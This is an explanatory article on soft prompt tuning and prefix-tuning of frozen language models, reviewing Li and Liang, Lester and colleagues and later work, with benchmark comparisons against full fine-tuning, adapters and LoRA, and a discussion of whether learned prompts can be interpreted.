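# Soft prompt tuning and prefix-tuning of language models, and whether the learned prompts can be interpreted

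## How language models read prompts and how they are adapted

Soft prompt tuning and prefix-tuning adapt a pre-trained language model to a task without changing the model itself, which is therefore called frozen. A developer puts a short sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) in front of the text that the model processes, and adjusts the vectors on examples of the task until the model produces the right output. The trained vectors are called a learned prompt. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) proposed prefix-tuning, and *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) proposed soft prompt tuning, which is simpler.

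Learned prompts are attractive because they are small. The largest model that Lester and colleagues adapted has 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, while a learned prompt of five vectors for it has 20,480. But a developer cannot read those numbers as they would read "Summarize this article", so they can have a prompt that works without knowing what it asks for or why it works. Researchers have tried several ways of translating learned prompts into words. It is still open whether a learned prompt holds knowledge about a field that a person could read, or only triggers behaviour that the model already had.

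### From text to vectors

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind all the models discussed here. A transformer has a table with one vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The paper's English-German translation model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, and each embedding in its standard version had 512 numbers. A transformer first replaces each input token with its embedding, then adds another vector to mark the token's position in the text. After that, the model works only with the resulting vectors, one per position.

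These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Learned prompts affect a language model's output through attention. At each position, an attention layer multiplies the current vector by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the layer compares that position's query with the keys of all the positions it can attend to. Better matches get larger weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Vaswani and colleagues write this as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key.

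For example, a layer might be updating "bank" in the three tokens "the river bank". If each key has four numbers, √d is 2. If the query of "bank" has a dot product (multiply number by number, then add up) of 4 with the key of "river", 2 with its own key and 0 with the key of "the", dividing by 2 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function raises e to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by the total, 11.11. The weights are therefore 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values, in the same order, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or about (0.76, 0.33). Most of the output for "bank" comes from "river". A real layer does this several times in parallel, in attention heads that each have their own matrices, and Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads.

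### Pre-training, fine-tuning and its cost

The matrices start out random, and pre-training sets their values by making the model predict text. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) sorts the common kinds of pre-training. GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict each token from the tokens to its left. BERT and RoBERTa fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. T5 and BART have an encoder that processes a damaged text and a decoder that writes out either the missing parts or the whole original. All of these models are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly measures how wrong the prediction was and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

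Full fine-tuning continues the same process on examples of one task. Given inputs x with target outputs y, it raises the sum of log p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), the log-probability of each output token given the input and the output so far. Every parameter can change, so each task ends up with its own complete copy of the model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) give the size of one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as 350 gigabytes, so separate copies for a hundred tasks would take 35 terabytes.

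To find out whether a cheaper method loses anything, researchers score the adapted models on test examples kept out of training. Four measures recur:

- Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of what the model gave is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer it gave).
- BLEU is the share of short word sequences in a generated text that also occur in a human reference text, with a penalty for brevity.
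- ROUGE is the overlap with a reference summary, counted in single words (ROUGE-1), word pairs (ROUGE-2) or the longest common subsequence (ROUGE-L).

BLEU and ROUGE reward shared wording, so a correct paraphrase can score badly.

Learned prompts are usually compared with two other methods that avoid full fine-tuning, adapters and LoRA. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, froze BERT's main weights and inserted adapters in every layer. An adapter is a small network that compresses each vector to a few numbers, expands it again and adds the result to the original. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, adapters scored 80.0 against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, with 3.6% as many trained parameters per task. LoRA, the method of Hu and colleagues, adds the product BA of two thin trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix W,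 without inserting new layers. In GPT-3, an attention matrix of 12,288 by 12,288 has about 151 million entries, while B and A at a width of 4 together have 98,304. The file for one task shrinks from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and a developer can add BA into W after training, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, count LoRA among the best-performing methods of its kind.

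### Written prompts

Adapters and LoRA change the model's computation, while a prompt changes only its input. Liu and colleagues give the example of a social media post, "I missed the bus today." If we add "I felt so" after the post, the model's next word classifies the emotion. If we instead put "English:" before the post and "French:" after it, the same model may translate it. A prompt made of ordinary tokens like these is called a hard prompt.

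*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented GPT-3, tested three kinds of prompt: an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one worked example (one-shot), and an instruction with as many examples as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). None of them changes the model's parameters. On CoQA, a test of question answering in conversation, GPT-3's F1 score was 81.5 with zero-shot prompts, 84.0 with one-shot prompts, and 85.0 with few-shot prompts.

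Hard prompts had limits in the models of that time. Lester and colleagues note that GPT-3 with few-shot prompts scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, while a fully fine-tuned T5 one-sixteenth its size scored 89.3. The input can hold only a limited number of examples, and its wording affects results a good deal, for reasons that are hard to guess. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) raised accuracy on a test of factual recall from 31.1% to 39.6% just by finding better phrasings and combining the answers they produced.

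### From hard prompts to soft prompts

A program can search for effective prompt wording, so that people don't have to guess it. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) did this for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. The template contains the review, a few "trigger" tokens, and a blank for the model to fill. The triggers start as placeholders. At each step, the program computes the gradient at one trigger's embedding, which gives the direction to move the embedding to make the right label more probable. It scores every token in the vocabulary by how far its embedding lies in that direction, tests the highest-scoring tokens, and keeps the one that performs best.

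The best prompt for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". It reached 91.4% accuracy, against 85.2% for the handwritten "this movie was". I would not put all of that gap down to the odd words, though, since

 the program also picked the label words that count as "positive" or "negative", and Shin and colleagues found that allowing three label words instead of one was worth about 10 points for RoBERTa by itself.

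The gradient in this search gives a direction in embedding space, but there is usually no token exactly where it leads, so AutoPrompt has to use a real token nearby. The model's frozen layers take vectors as input, however, and can process any vector of the right length. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the vectors directly, without searching for real tokens, to produce a soft prompt. Liu and colleagues describe this step as removing two constraints, since the vectors need not be embeddings of real words and have their own parameters, separate from the model's.

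Prompt tuning adds trained vectors only at the input. If the text has n tokens and the prompt has p vectors, the model receives p + n vectors and processes them all as usual. At every higher layer, the frozen model computes the vectors at the prompt positions. Prefix-tuning instead adds trained keys and values to every layer, and the other positions can attend to them.

Adding a prefix position whose key scores 2 and whose value is (0, 2) to the "river bank" example raises the softmax total to 18.50. The prefix gets an attention weight of 0.40, and the weights of "river", "bank" and "the" fall to 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. The output for "bank" moves from (0.76, 0.33) to (0.45, 1.00) without any change to the model's parameters.

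Li and Liang rank hard prompts lowest in expressive power, soft prompts higher and prefixes highest. A hard prompt is a soft prompt whose vectors all come from the embedding table. Hu and colleagues object that any prompt uses up positions that the task's own text could have filled, and suspect this hurts performance. The loss of space looks modest at commonly used lengths. Even a prefix of 200 positions, the best length Li and Liang found for summarisation, would take up about a tenth of GPT-3's 2,048-token window.

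### Three questions about a learned prompt

Three questions about learned prompts are easily confused: whether a person can read the prompt, whether that reading is faithful, and whether the prompt adds knowledge or only elicits knowledge the model already has. Answering one does not answer the others.

A prompt can be made of real words and still be unreadable. For the relation between a person and the position they held, AutoPrompt found the trigger words "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", which nobody would write as an instruction. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, report that this prompt makes BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test. The word "consecrated" hints at the reason, but only to someone who already knows the result.

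An interpretation can also be fluent but wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an interpretation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model does. They argue that human judges cannot establish faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the interpretation. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that more plausible explanations tended to be more faithful, but the sample was small, and the overall trend is little help in judging whether a particular interpretation is faithful.

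Jacovi and Goldberg describe several tests of an interpretation, including whether it leads to the same decisions as the model it interprets. The natural way to apply this test to a learned prompt is to give the model the interpretation as a hard prompt and compare the outputs. Matching outputs are good evidence for the interpretation, but a mismatch is harder to interpret because the model may be poor at following instructions. Li and Liang found in early trials that written task instructions failed with GPT-2 and BART. Jacovi and Goldberg also call for grading faithfulness by degree, since any interpretation simplifies and will be wrong somewhere.

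The best experiment tests whether prompts show what a model knows. Jiang and colleagues reasoned that a prompt gives a lower bound on a model's knowledge, because a bad prompt can miss a fact that a better one would retrieve. That holds only if the prompt itself doesn't supply the answers. Zhong and colleagues trained soft prompts to make BERT complete facts such as "Dante was born in ___", using a separate set of facts for training, and raised accuracy to 48.6%, from 42.2% with AutoPrompt. When they trained soft prompts the same way on a copy of BERT with random parameters, which had learned nothing, it still completed some of the facts correctly.

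The prompts did this mostly by producing the most common answer. In the test set, 60% of the answers for native language are French. The data also contains subtler regularities, and a simple word-counting classifier without a language model reached 24.6% by learning, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. The prompts therefore seem to have learned statistics about the answers more than separate facts.

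Zhong and colleagues then split the test into easy facts, which a model fitted only to the training data could predict, and hard facts, which it could not.

| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Soft prompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Most of the gain over handwritten prompts is on the easy facts, where the prompt could have learned the answer pattern. The gain of almost nine points on the hard facts suggests that soft prompts also retrieve more of what BERT had stored. Zhong and colleagues caution that some hard facts may be predictable in ways their classifiers missed, and that they cannot tell whether any single answer came from a pattern the prompt learned or from what BERT had stored. Two years later, *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of such experiments, still called it unclear whether optimised prompts do better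 because they leak new knowledge into the model.

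## Prefix-tuning GPT-2 and BART

Written instructions had failed with GPT-2 and BART, but Li and Liang reasoned that other kinds of context could still steer such models. For example, a model gives "Obama" a much higher probability when "Barack" comes before it. They used gradient descent to search for a context that would steer a model through a whole task.

Li and Liang (2021) tested prefix-tuning mainly on table-to-text, in which GPT-2 describes a small table in a sentence. The table is written out as a line of text, such as "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop", and a correct output is "Starbucks serves coffee." They also used BART to summarise news articles.

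### The prefix as free parameters

At each position i, GPT-2 computes activations hᵢ, which here means the keys and values of every layer at that position, from the token zᵢ and the activations of all earlier positions. Prefix-tuning adds a few positions before the table and has a separate rule for them:

- At a prefix position, hᵢ = P[i], which is row i of a trainable matrix P.
- At every other position, hᵢ = LM(zᵢ, h₍<ᵢ₎), computed by the frozen model as usual.

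The activations at prefix positions are therefore free parameters. They do not come from tokens, and a prefix key in layer 12 does not have to be computed from the activations in layer 11. The activations at the other positions still depend on P, because every later token can attend to the prefix.

Prefix-tuning maximizes the log-probability of the output tokens, as full fine-tuning does, but updates only P. In each training step, the model processes the prefix, a table and the correct description, and the loss counts only the description's tokens. The gradient must pass back through all the frozen layers to reach the prefix, so training is only moderately faster than full fine-tuning. One pass over 22,000 examples took Li and Liang 0.2 hours, compared with 0.3 hours for full fine-tuning.

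Prefix-tuning mainly saves storage. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers and a vector size of 1,024, according to *AlphaTuning* (2022), a paper on adapting compressed models. Each prefix position needs a key vector and a value vector in every layer, so a five-position prefix has 5 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 245,760 numbers. That is 0.07% of the model's 345 million parameters, which Li and Liang round to 0.1%. At four bytes per number, the prefix takes about one megabyte and the model about 1.4 gigabytes. Li and Liang used five positions for two of their table-to-text datasets and ten for the third, which doubles the prefix's size.

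BART gets two prefixes, one before the article in its encoder and one before the summary in its decoder.

Small prefixes would also suit a service that adapts a model to each user. Li and Liang point out that the service could add or delete a user by adding or deleting a prefix, and could process different users' requests in the same batch, because users share everything except the prefix.

### Training through a network that is later discarded

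When Li and Liang trained P directly, the results were very sensitive to the learning rate (the size of each training step) and to the starting values, and the final scores were slightly lower. They did not establish why.

They generated P from a smaller matrix, a step known as reparametrization. Each prefix position has a row of 512 numbers in this matrix, which a feedforward network expands into the 49,152 numbers that the position needs across all layers. Gradient descent trains the matrix and the network together. All the positions share one network, so adjusting its weights changes many keys and values at once.

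This increases the number of parameters to train. A single matrix that turns 512 numbers into 49,152 has about 25 million entries, a hundred times as many as the finished prefix. But the short rows are the same for every input, so the network's output is too. After training, the developer runs the network once, saves the resulting keys and values, and deletes the network, so the 0.1% figure counts only the saved keys and values.

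In *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) offer a partial explanation of why this helps. When P is trained directly, the key and the value at a position are separate parameters. With the network, both come from the same short row, so learning about one also informs the other. They analysed how fast the error in estimating the prefix shrinks with the number of examples, n, in a simplified attention head. The error can shrink as slowly as 1/log n when keys and values are separate, and at best at about √(log n / n) when they share a source. Halving the error from 10,000 examples would take 100 million examples at the slow rate and about 47,000 at the fast one.

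The analysis assumes that the ideal prefix has this shared structure, and it concerns the amount of data needed, not the sensitivity to the learning rate. The experiments are more convincing. Le and colleagues repeated Li and Liang's summarisation test and found a large drop in ROUGE-L, from 34.36 with the network to 29.89 without it. On the table-to-text dataset E2E, BLEU fell only from 69.9 to 68.0. They also found that in image classification, using one vector as both key and value, with no network, still clearly beat using separate keys and values, so the sharing seems to matter more than the network itself.

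The network does not always help. In *P-Tuning v2*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021) trained prefixes for language-understanding tasks and found that the network helped on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, made little difference on yes/no questions, and hurt on one dataset for labelling who did what to whom. By contrast, in *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) trained prefixes for mathematical reasoning and found that the network helped at every prefix size, and most at the smallest. Good initial values may be a substitute for the network. *Cartridges* (2025), a method for storing documents in trained keys and values, starts from the keys and values of real text and works without a network.

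### Table descriptions and summaries

Li and Liang tested table-to-text on three datasets. E2E has about 50,000 examples, all about restaurants. WebNLG has 22,000 examples that state facts about entities in 14 categories, such as monuments, and five of those categories occur only in the test set. DART has 82,000 examples on open topics, with many tables from Wikipedia. They compared prefix-tuning with full fine-tuning, with training only the top two layers, and with adapters of two sizes. The BLEU scores for GPT-2 medium were:

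| Method | E2E | WebNLG, seen categories | WebNLG, unseen categories | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 68.2 | 64.2 | 27.7 | 46.2 |
| Top two layers | 68.1 | 53.6 | 18.9 | 41.0 |
| Adapters (3%) | 68.9 | 60.4 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| Adapters (0.1%) | 66.3 | 54.5 | 45.1 | 42.4 |
| Prefix (0.1%) | 69.7 | 62.9 | 45.6 | 46.4 |

The scores are dated, since GPT-2 medium is tiny by today's standards, but the comparison between methods on the same model is still informative. The prefix beat adapters of the same size on every dataset, by 4.1 BLEU on average, and roughly matched full fine-tuning. E2E is a poor test of the differences between methods, because training only the top two layers did as well there as training the whole model. WebNLG and DART are better tests. On the categories seen in training, full fine-tuning still scored slightly higher than the prefix.

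Prefix-tuning did not match full fine-tuning on summarisation. The XSUM dataset has 225,000 BBC articles, with an average length of 431 words and summaries of about 23 words. Full fine-tuning of BART reached a ROUGE-L score of 37.25. A prefix with 2% as many parameters as the model reached 36.05, and one with 0.1% reached 35.05. Li and Liang suggest three possible reasons, which they did not test separately: XSUM has about four times as many training examples as the table datasets, its inputs are 17 times longer, and a summariser has to work out which parts of an article matter.

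### Few examples and unseen topics

Li and Liang tested whether prefix-tuning does better than full fine-tuning when training data is scarce. From both E2E and XSUM, they drew five random subsets at each of four sizes (50, 100, 200 and 500 examples) and trained twice on each subset, so every score is an average over ten models. On E2E, the table-to-text task, prefix-tuning beat full fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU on average, and the gap narrowed as the number of examples grew.

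With few training examples, both prefix-tuning and full fine-tuning left out facts, but full fine-tuning was more likely to get facts wrong. One table listed a coffee shop called The Eagle with a customer rating of "average". The models fully fine-tuned on 100 and 200 examples wrote that the rating was low, while the prefix-tuned models reported it correctly.

The most striking number in the table above is for WebNLG's unseen categories, where the prefix scored 45.6 and full fine-tuning 27.7. It is tempting to conclude that a prefix learns the task in a more general form. Three other results make that doubtful:

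- Adapters of the larger size did even better, at 48.3. Hu and colleagues later ran LoRA on the same test and got 46.7. All of these methods leave the model's original weights alone, so the advantage seems to come from that and not from anything special about prefixes.
- In GPT-2 large, full fine-tuning rose to 43.1 on the unseen categories and the prefix to 47.7. The gap of 18 points shrank to less than five.
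- The best earlier system that Li and Liang list, a fully fine-tuned T5, scored 52.8. Full fine-tuning does not have to fail on new categories.

Li and Liang suspect that preserving the weights helps because pre-training on general text has already prepared the model for many topics, but they call the reason an open question.

"Prefix-Tuning: Optimizing Continuous Prompts for Generation" reports two similar tests on summarization. In the first, BART was trained on news articles and tested on sports articles, and prefix-tuning got a ROUGE-L score of 31.51, against 30.26 for full fine-tuning. In the second, BART was trained on world, UK and business news and tested on other news sections, such as health and technology, and the scores were nearly equal, at 31.47 and 31.15. The prefix's advantage was larger when the topic changed more, though two tests are too few to establish a pattern.

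Sample outputs show the kinds of error behind the WebNLG scores. One input listed the footballer Alaa Abdul-Zahra, his two clubs, and Amar Osim, who managed one of them. The fully fine-tuned model wrote that the footballer managed the club. The prefix-tuned model named the right manager but omitted the second club. Li and Liang describe this as typical of unseen categories, where prefix-tuning tends to omit information and full fine-tuning tends to produce false statements. But the prefix-tuned model also made false statements, such as describing a ship owned by Costa Crociere, a company in Genoa, as "owned by the Costa Rican tourist resort of Genoa". The frozen model apparently had too little information about the company, and a prefix trained on other categories could not supply it.

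### Length, depth, position and starting words

Li and Liang then varied one part of the design at a time. Longer prefixes improved test scores up to about 10 positions for table-to-text and 200 for summarisation. Beyond that, training loss kept falling but test scores dropped slightly, which suggests overfitting.

Training vectors only at the input, as a soft prompt does, worked much worse than training the full prefix. On E2E, one input vector reached 48.1 BLEU, ten reached 62.2 and twenty reached 61.9, compared with 69.7 for the full prefix. The comparison isn't quite fair, because twenty input vectors have 20,480 trained parameters and the five-position prefix has twelve times as many. But doubling the input vectors from ten to twenty brought no gain, so the number of parameters alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Access to the higher layers seems to matter, at least in a model as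 small as GPT-2 medium.

Li and Liang also treat the input-only score as a ceiling for hard prompts, because every hard prompt is a special case of a soft prompt. The best possible soft prompt would score at least as high as any hard prompt, but gradient descent may not have found it, so a well-chosen hard prompt could in principle score higher than 62.2.

Placing the trained activations between the table and the description, instead of before both, lowered the E2E score to between 66.7 and 67.9. GPT-2 attends only to earlier positions, so activations in the middle can influence how the model writes the description but not how it encodes the table. The drop is small, so most of the prefix's effect on this task does not depend on changing how the model encodes the table.

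The prefix's starting values mattered a great deal when data was scarce. Random values led to low scores that varied widely from run to run. Starting from the activations that GPT-2 computes for real words worked much better. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", were slightly better than unrelated ones such as "elephant", but even "elephant" beat random values. Li and Liang attribute this to real activations keeping the prefix close to what the frozen model normally processes. Gupta and colleagues report a similar advantage with a much newer model, where starting from the text of worked examples raised accuracy at every prefix size they tried.

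### Prefix-tuning after 2021

Li and Liang tested prefix-tuning only on tasks in which the model writes text. Liu, Ji and colleagues applied trained vectors in every layer to language understanding, in a method called P-tuning v2. They describe it as an adaptation of earlier work, not a new concept. The main change is that a small trained classifier on top of the model predicts the label, instead of the model predicting a word that stands for it. The classifier can also label every token in a text, for example to mark where an answer begins and ends.

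The P-tuning v2 paper tested models with about 300 million to 10 billion parameters. Its method trained between 0.1% and 3% as many parameters as the model has. On BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions, RoBERTa-large scored 86.9 with full fine-tuning, 84.8 with P-tuning v2 and 62.3 with trained vectors only at the input. A model with 10 billion parameters scored between 88.7 and 88.8 with all three methods. The difference was largest on SQuAD 1.1, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. RoBERTa-large reached an F1 score of 94.6 with full fine-tuning, 94.4 with P-tuning v2 and 12.0 with input vectors only.

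Liu, Ji and colleagues conclude that their method matches full fine-tuning across sizes and tasks, which slightly overstates their results. With their method, BERT-large scored five points below full fine-tuning on SQuAD 1.1 and more than eight points below on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions. Simple classification usually worked best with fewer than 20 prompt positions, and token labelling with around 100. For the same number of layers, putting vectors in later layers worked better than putting them in early ones. On one task, using only the last eight of BERT-large's 24 layers worked nearly as well as using all of them.

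Results with later, larger models are mixed. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, trained LLaMA2-7B-Chat on one example per class. The original prefix-tuning method scored far below LoRA, with 5.6% against 36.2% accuracy at recognising emotions and 61.3% against 90.1% at sorting encyclopedia entries. The gaps were smaller with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, at 21.2% against 26.8% and 82.0% against 89.5%. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* attributes the original method's weakness to the prefix and input competing for the same attention weights. Full fine-tuning also beat the prefix in all of these tests, the reverse of what Li and Liang found with little data, although one example per class is an extreme case. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) also found prefixes weaker than LoRA, in a set-up where a second model generates the prefix or the LoRA matrices. The prefix version got 50.4% of answers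 exactly right, against 56.5% for a LoRA version of the same size.

Other recent experiments favour the prefix. A, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on English examples and tested in 15 languages whether it could tell if one sentence follows from another. They placed the prefix only in the final layers and limited LoRA to a width of 4 so that both methods trained about the same number of parameters. Prefix-tuning averaged 78.7% and LoRA 74.4%. The prefix also led in English, by 93.9% to 90.3%, so its advantage was not limited to transfer to new languages. A wider LoRA might have closed the gap.

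Gupta and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on long worked solutions and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The prefix-tuned version answered 41.9% correctly, more than the versions trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning. On recent problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, no method improved on the original model's score of roughly 13%. Gupta and colleagues tried many prefix lengths and reported the best, while Wang and colleagues fixed the prefix at 32 positions. Differences like this make it hard to say whether prefix-tuning is weak on modern models or just harder to set up well.

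In practice, people use LoRA more than prefix-tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists LoRA as the standard method and prefix-tuning as niche. Limited software support may be part of the reason. Gupta and colleagues note that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, did not support prefix-tuning, and they believe this has kept most researchers from testing it on tasks with long outputs.

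## Prompt tuning T5 at growing model sizes

Li and Liang found that vectors trained only at the input worked much worse than a full prefix, but they tested this only on GPT-2 medium. Lester and colleagues trained input vectors for models up to 32 times larger and found that this weakness shrank as the models grew. Their scores are outdated, since T5 dates from 2019 and far stronger models have replaced it, including the reasoning models for which researchers trained soft prompts in 2026. The experiments are still useful because they vary model size and prompt design separately and include an early attempt to interpret the trained vectors.

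### A trained matrix in front of the input

T5 handles every task as text generation, so it answers a yes/no question by generating a word such as "True". The embeddings of the input form a matrix X, with one row per token, and the soft prompt is a second matrix, P, with rows of the same width. T5 receives the two joined as [P; X]. Training changes only P, to increase log Pr(Y | [P; X]), where Y is the correct output.

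Each embedding in T5-XXL, the version with 11 billion parameters, has 4,096 numbers, so a five-vector prompt has 20,480 parameters. Lester and colleagues normally used 100 vectors, or 409,600 parameters, which is under 0.004% of the model. At four bytes per number, that prompt takes 1.6 megabytes, while a full copy of T5-XXL takes 42 gigabytes. Training a prompt still takes substantial computing power. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, a 100-vector prompt for T5-XXL needed almost four hours on 16 of Google's TPU v3 chips.

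Unlike a prefix's vectors, the vectors at a soft prompt's positions change in T5's higher layers depending on the text that follows, because the encoder attends in both directions. Lester and colleagues also did without the extra network that Li and Liang needed to stabilise training.

### The gap to full fine-tuning

Lester and colleagues trained a separate prompt for each of the eight SuperGLUE tasks, in five sizes of T5 from 77 million to 11 billion parameters. They compared prompt tuning with full fine-tuning on each task and with a stronger baseline, a single model fine-tuned on all the tasks. Prompt tuning scored well below fine-tuning in the small models, but the gap closed as the models grew. With T5-XXL, the largest, it matched even the stronger baseline, and its SuperGLUE score, averaged over five prompts per task, was 90.5.

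Prompt tuning also beat few-shot prompts by a wide margin. T5-Large with a soft prompt outscored GPT-3, which is over 220 times larger. But prompt tuning used far more data. A soft prompt for BoolQ is trained on 9,427 questions, while a written prompt typically has room for fewer than 50 examples, as Lester and Constant note in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* (2022).

Lester and Constant suggest that size helps because a larger model needs "less of a 'push'" to perform a task. They offer this as an intuition and did not test it directly.

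Later work supports the trend but does not show parity on every task. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, adapted models of 1 to 16 billion parameters to translation and summarisation, and the gap between full fine-tuning and parameter-efficient methods narrowed substantially as the models grew. No method was best in every setting. Prompt tuning tended to beat LoRA with only a few thousand examples, and LoRA often did better with more. Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, used mT5, the multilingual T5, and found that prompt tuning fell far below full fine-tuning on English summarisation even at 13 billion parameters. SuperGLUE answers are labels or short phrases, so matching full fine-tuning there is weak evidence that prompt tuning would match it on tasks with longer outputs.

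### Length, starting values and pre-training

Lester and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time. They tried prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. Most models needed more than one vector to do well, but T5-XXL performed well with a single vector, which is just 4,096 numbers. Going beyond 20 vectors brought only marginal gains. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, reports that extra length stops helping beyond 20 vectors for T5-Large and five for the next size up, T5-XL.

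Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of prompt length more precisely in a model with 1 billion parameters. They fitted the formula L = A / (Xᵅ Dᵝ) + E, where L is the test loss, X the prompt length, D the number of training examples and E the loss that remains however large X and D become. The absolute value of α, the exponent for prompt length, was far below 0.01. Even if α were 0.01, going from 50 vectors to 600 would shrink the removable part of the loss by only 2.5%. Longer prompts also made training less stable.

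Lester and colleagues compared prompts that started as random numbers, as embeddings of common vocabulary tokens, and as embeddings of the task's class labels, such as "True" and "False". Class labels worked best and random numbers worst, with large gaps in the smaller models. The differences disappeared at XXL size.

T5's original pre-training suited prompt tuning poorly. The model received text with stretches replaced by markers and learned to output each marker followed by the missing words. It had therefore never been trained on intact text, as input or output, and every output it was trained to produce began with a marker. Full fine-tuning easily overrides this pattern, but prompt tuning worked well at only two of the five model sizes. On many tasks, the three middle sizes scored 0% because they copied parts of the input or wrote nothing instead of producing a valid label. Adding a marker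 to the start of the correct answers barely helped.

More pre-training did help. Lester and colleagues trained T5 for up to 100,000 further steps, a tenth of the original number, on continuing ordinary text. After that, prompt tuning worked reliably at every size. T5-XXL had already worked without the extra training and gained little from it. This bears on whether a prompt only triggers behaviour that the model already had. In the middle sizes, the prompt could not get the model to write a plain answer until the extra training had changed the weights so that the model wrote plain text. But T5-Small and T5-XXL did learn to answer without that step.

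### P-tuning, WARP and soft words

Three other groups published methods for training input vectors in the same few months, all more complex than prompt tuning. *WARP* (Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May, 2021) describes a method, tested mainly on a frozen RoBERTa, that places trained vectors around the input and also trains one vector for each possible answer. The model compares its output at a blank position with these answer vectors, so the method can classify text but cannot generate it. It scored 81.6 on GLUE with fewer than 25,000 trained parameters, compared with 88.1 for full fine-tuning of the same model.

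P-tuning puts trained vectors at several places in a template, for example before and after the name in a question about a person. As in prefix-tuning, a small network generates the vectors during training only. *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reports that P-tuning raised a frozen 11-billion-parameter model's accuracy at completing facts to 64.2%, from 23.1% with handwritten prompts. The paper concludes that language models hold much more knowledge than people had assumed. Part of the gain could come from the prompts learning which answers are common, which Zhong and colleagues showed can happen with similar prompts. For SuperGLUE, P-tuning trained the model's weights together with the prompt, so those results provide little evidence of what a prompt can do alone.

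Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, also tested factual recall. They started from written prompts such as "performed until his death in" and used gradient descent to adjust each word's vector, making it a "soft word". Training could weaken "performed" and "his" so that the prompt would also suit a female painter. They combined several such prompts with learned weights, and in some versions added small trained changes at every layer. With BERT-large, accuracy on one set of facts rose from 39.4% to 51.0%, and nearly all of the gain came from adjusting the word vectors. Prompts that started from random vectors reached 51.9%, so the informative wording had contributed almost nothing. Some of the gain remained when none of the test answers had appeared in training, so the prompts had not merely memorised common answers.

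### Training on Wikipedia and testing elsewhere

Lester and colleagues expected a frozen model to cope better with domain shift. To test this, they trained on SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, and tested on six other question-answering datasets without further training. The F1 scores are averages over three runs:

| Dataset | Source of the text | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Difference |
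|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | School science textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | Medical articles | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| RACE | English exams | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

Prompt tuning scored higher on four of the six new datasets, and its average over all six was 2.0 points higher. That lead comes from TextbookQA, where prompt tuning scored 12.5 points higher; without that dataset, the average difference is −0.1. TextbookQA scores varied by about three points between runs, so the gap is unlikely to be chance, but a gap that large appeared on only one dataset.

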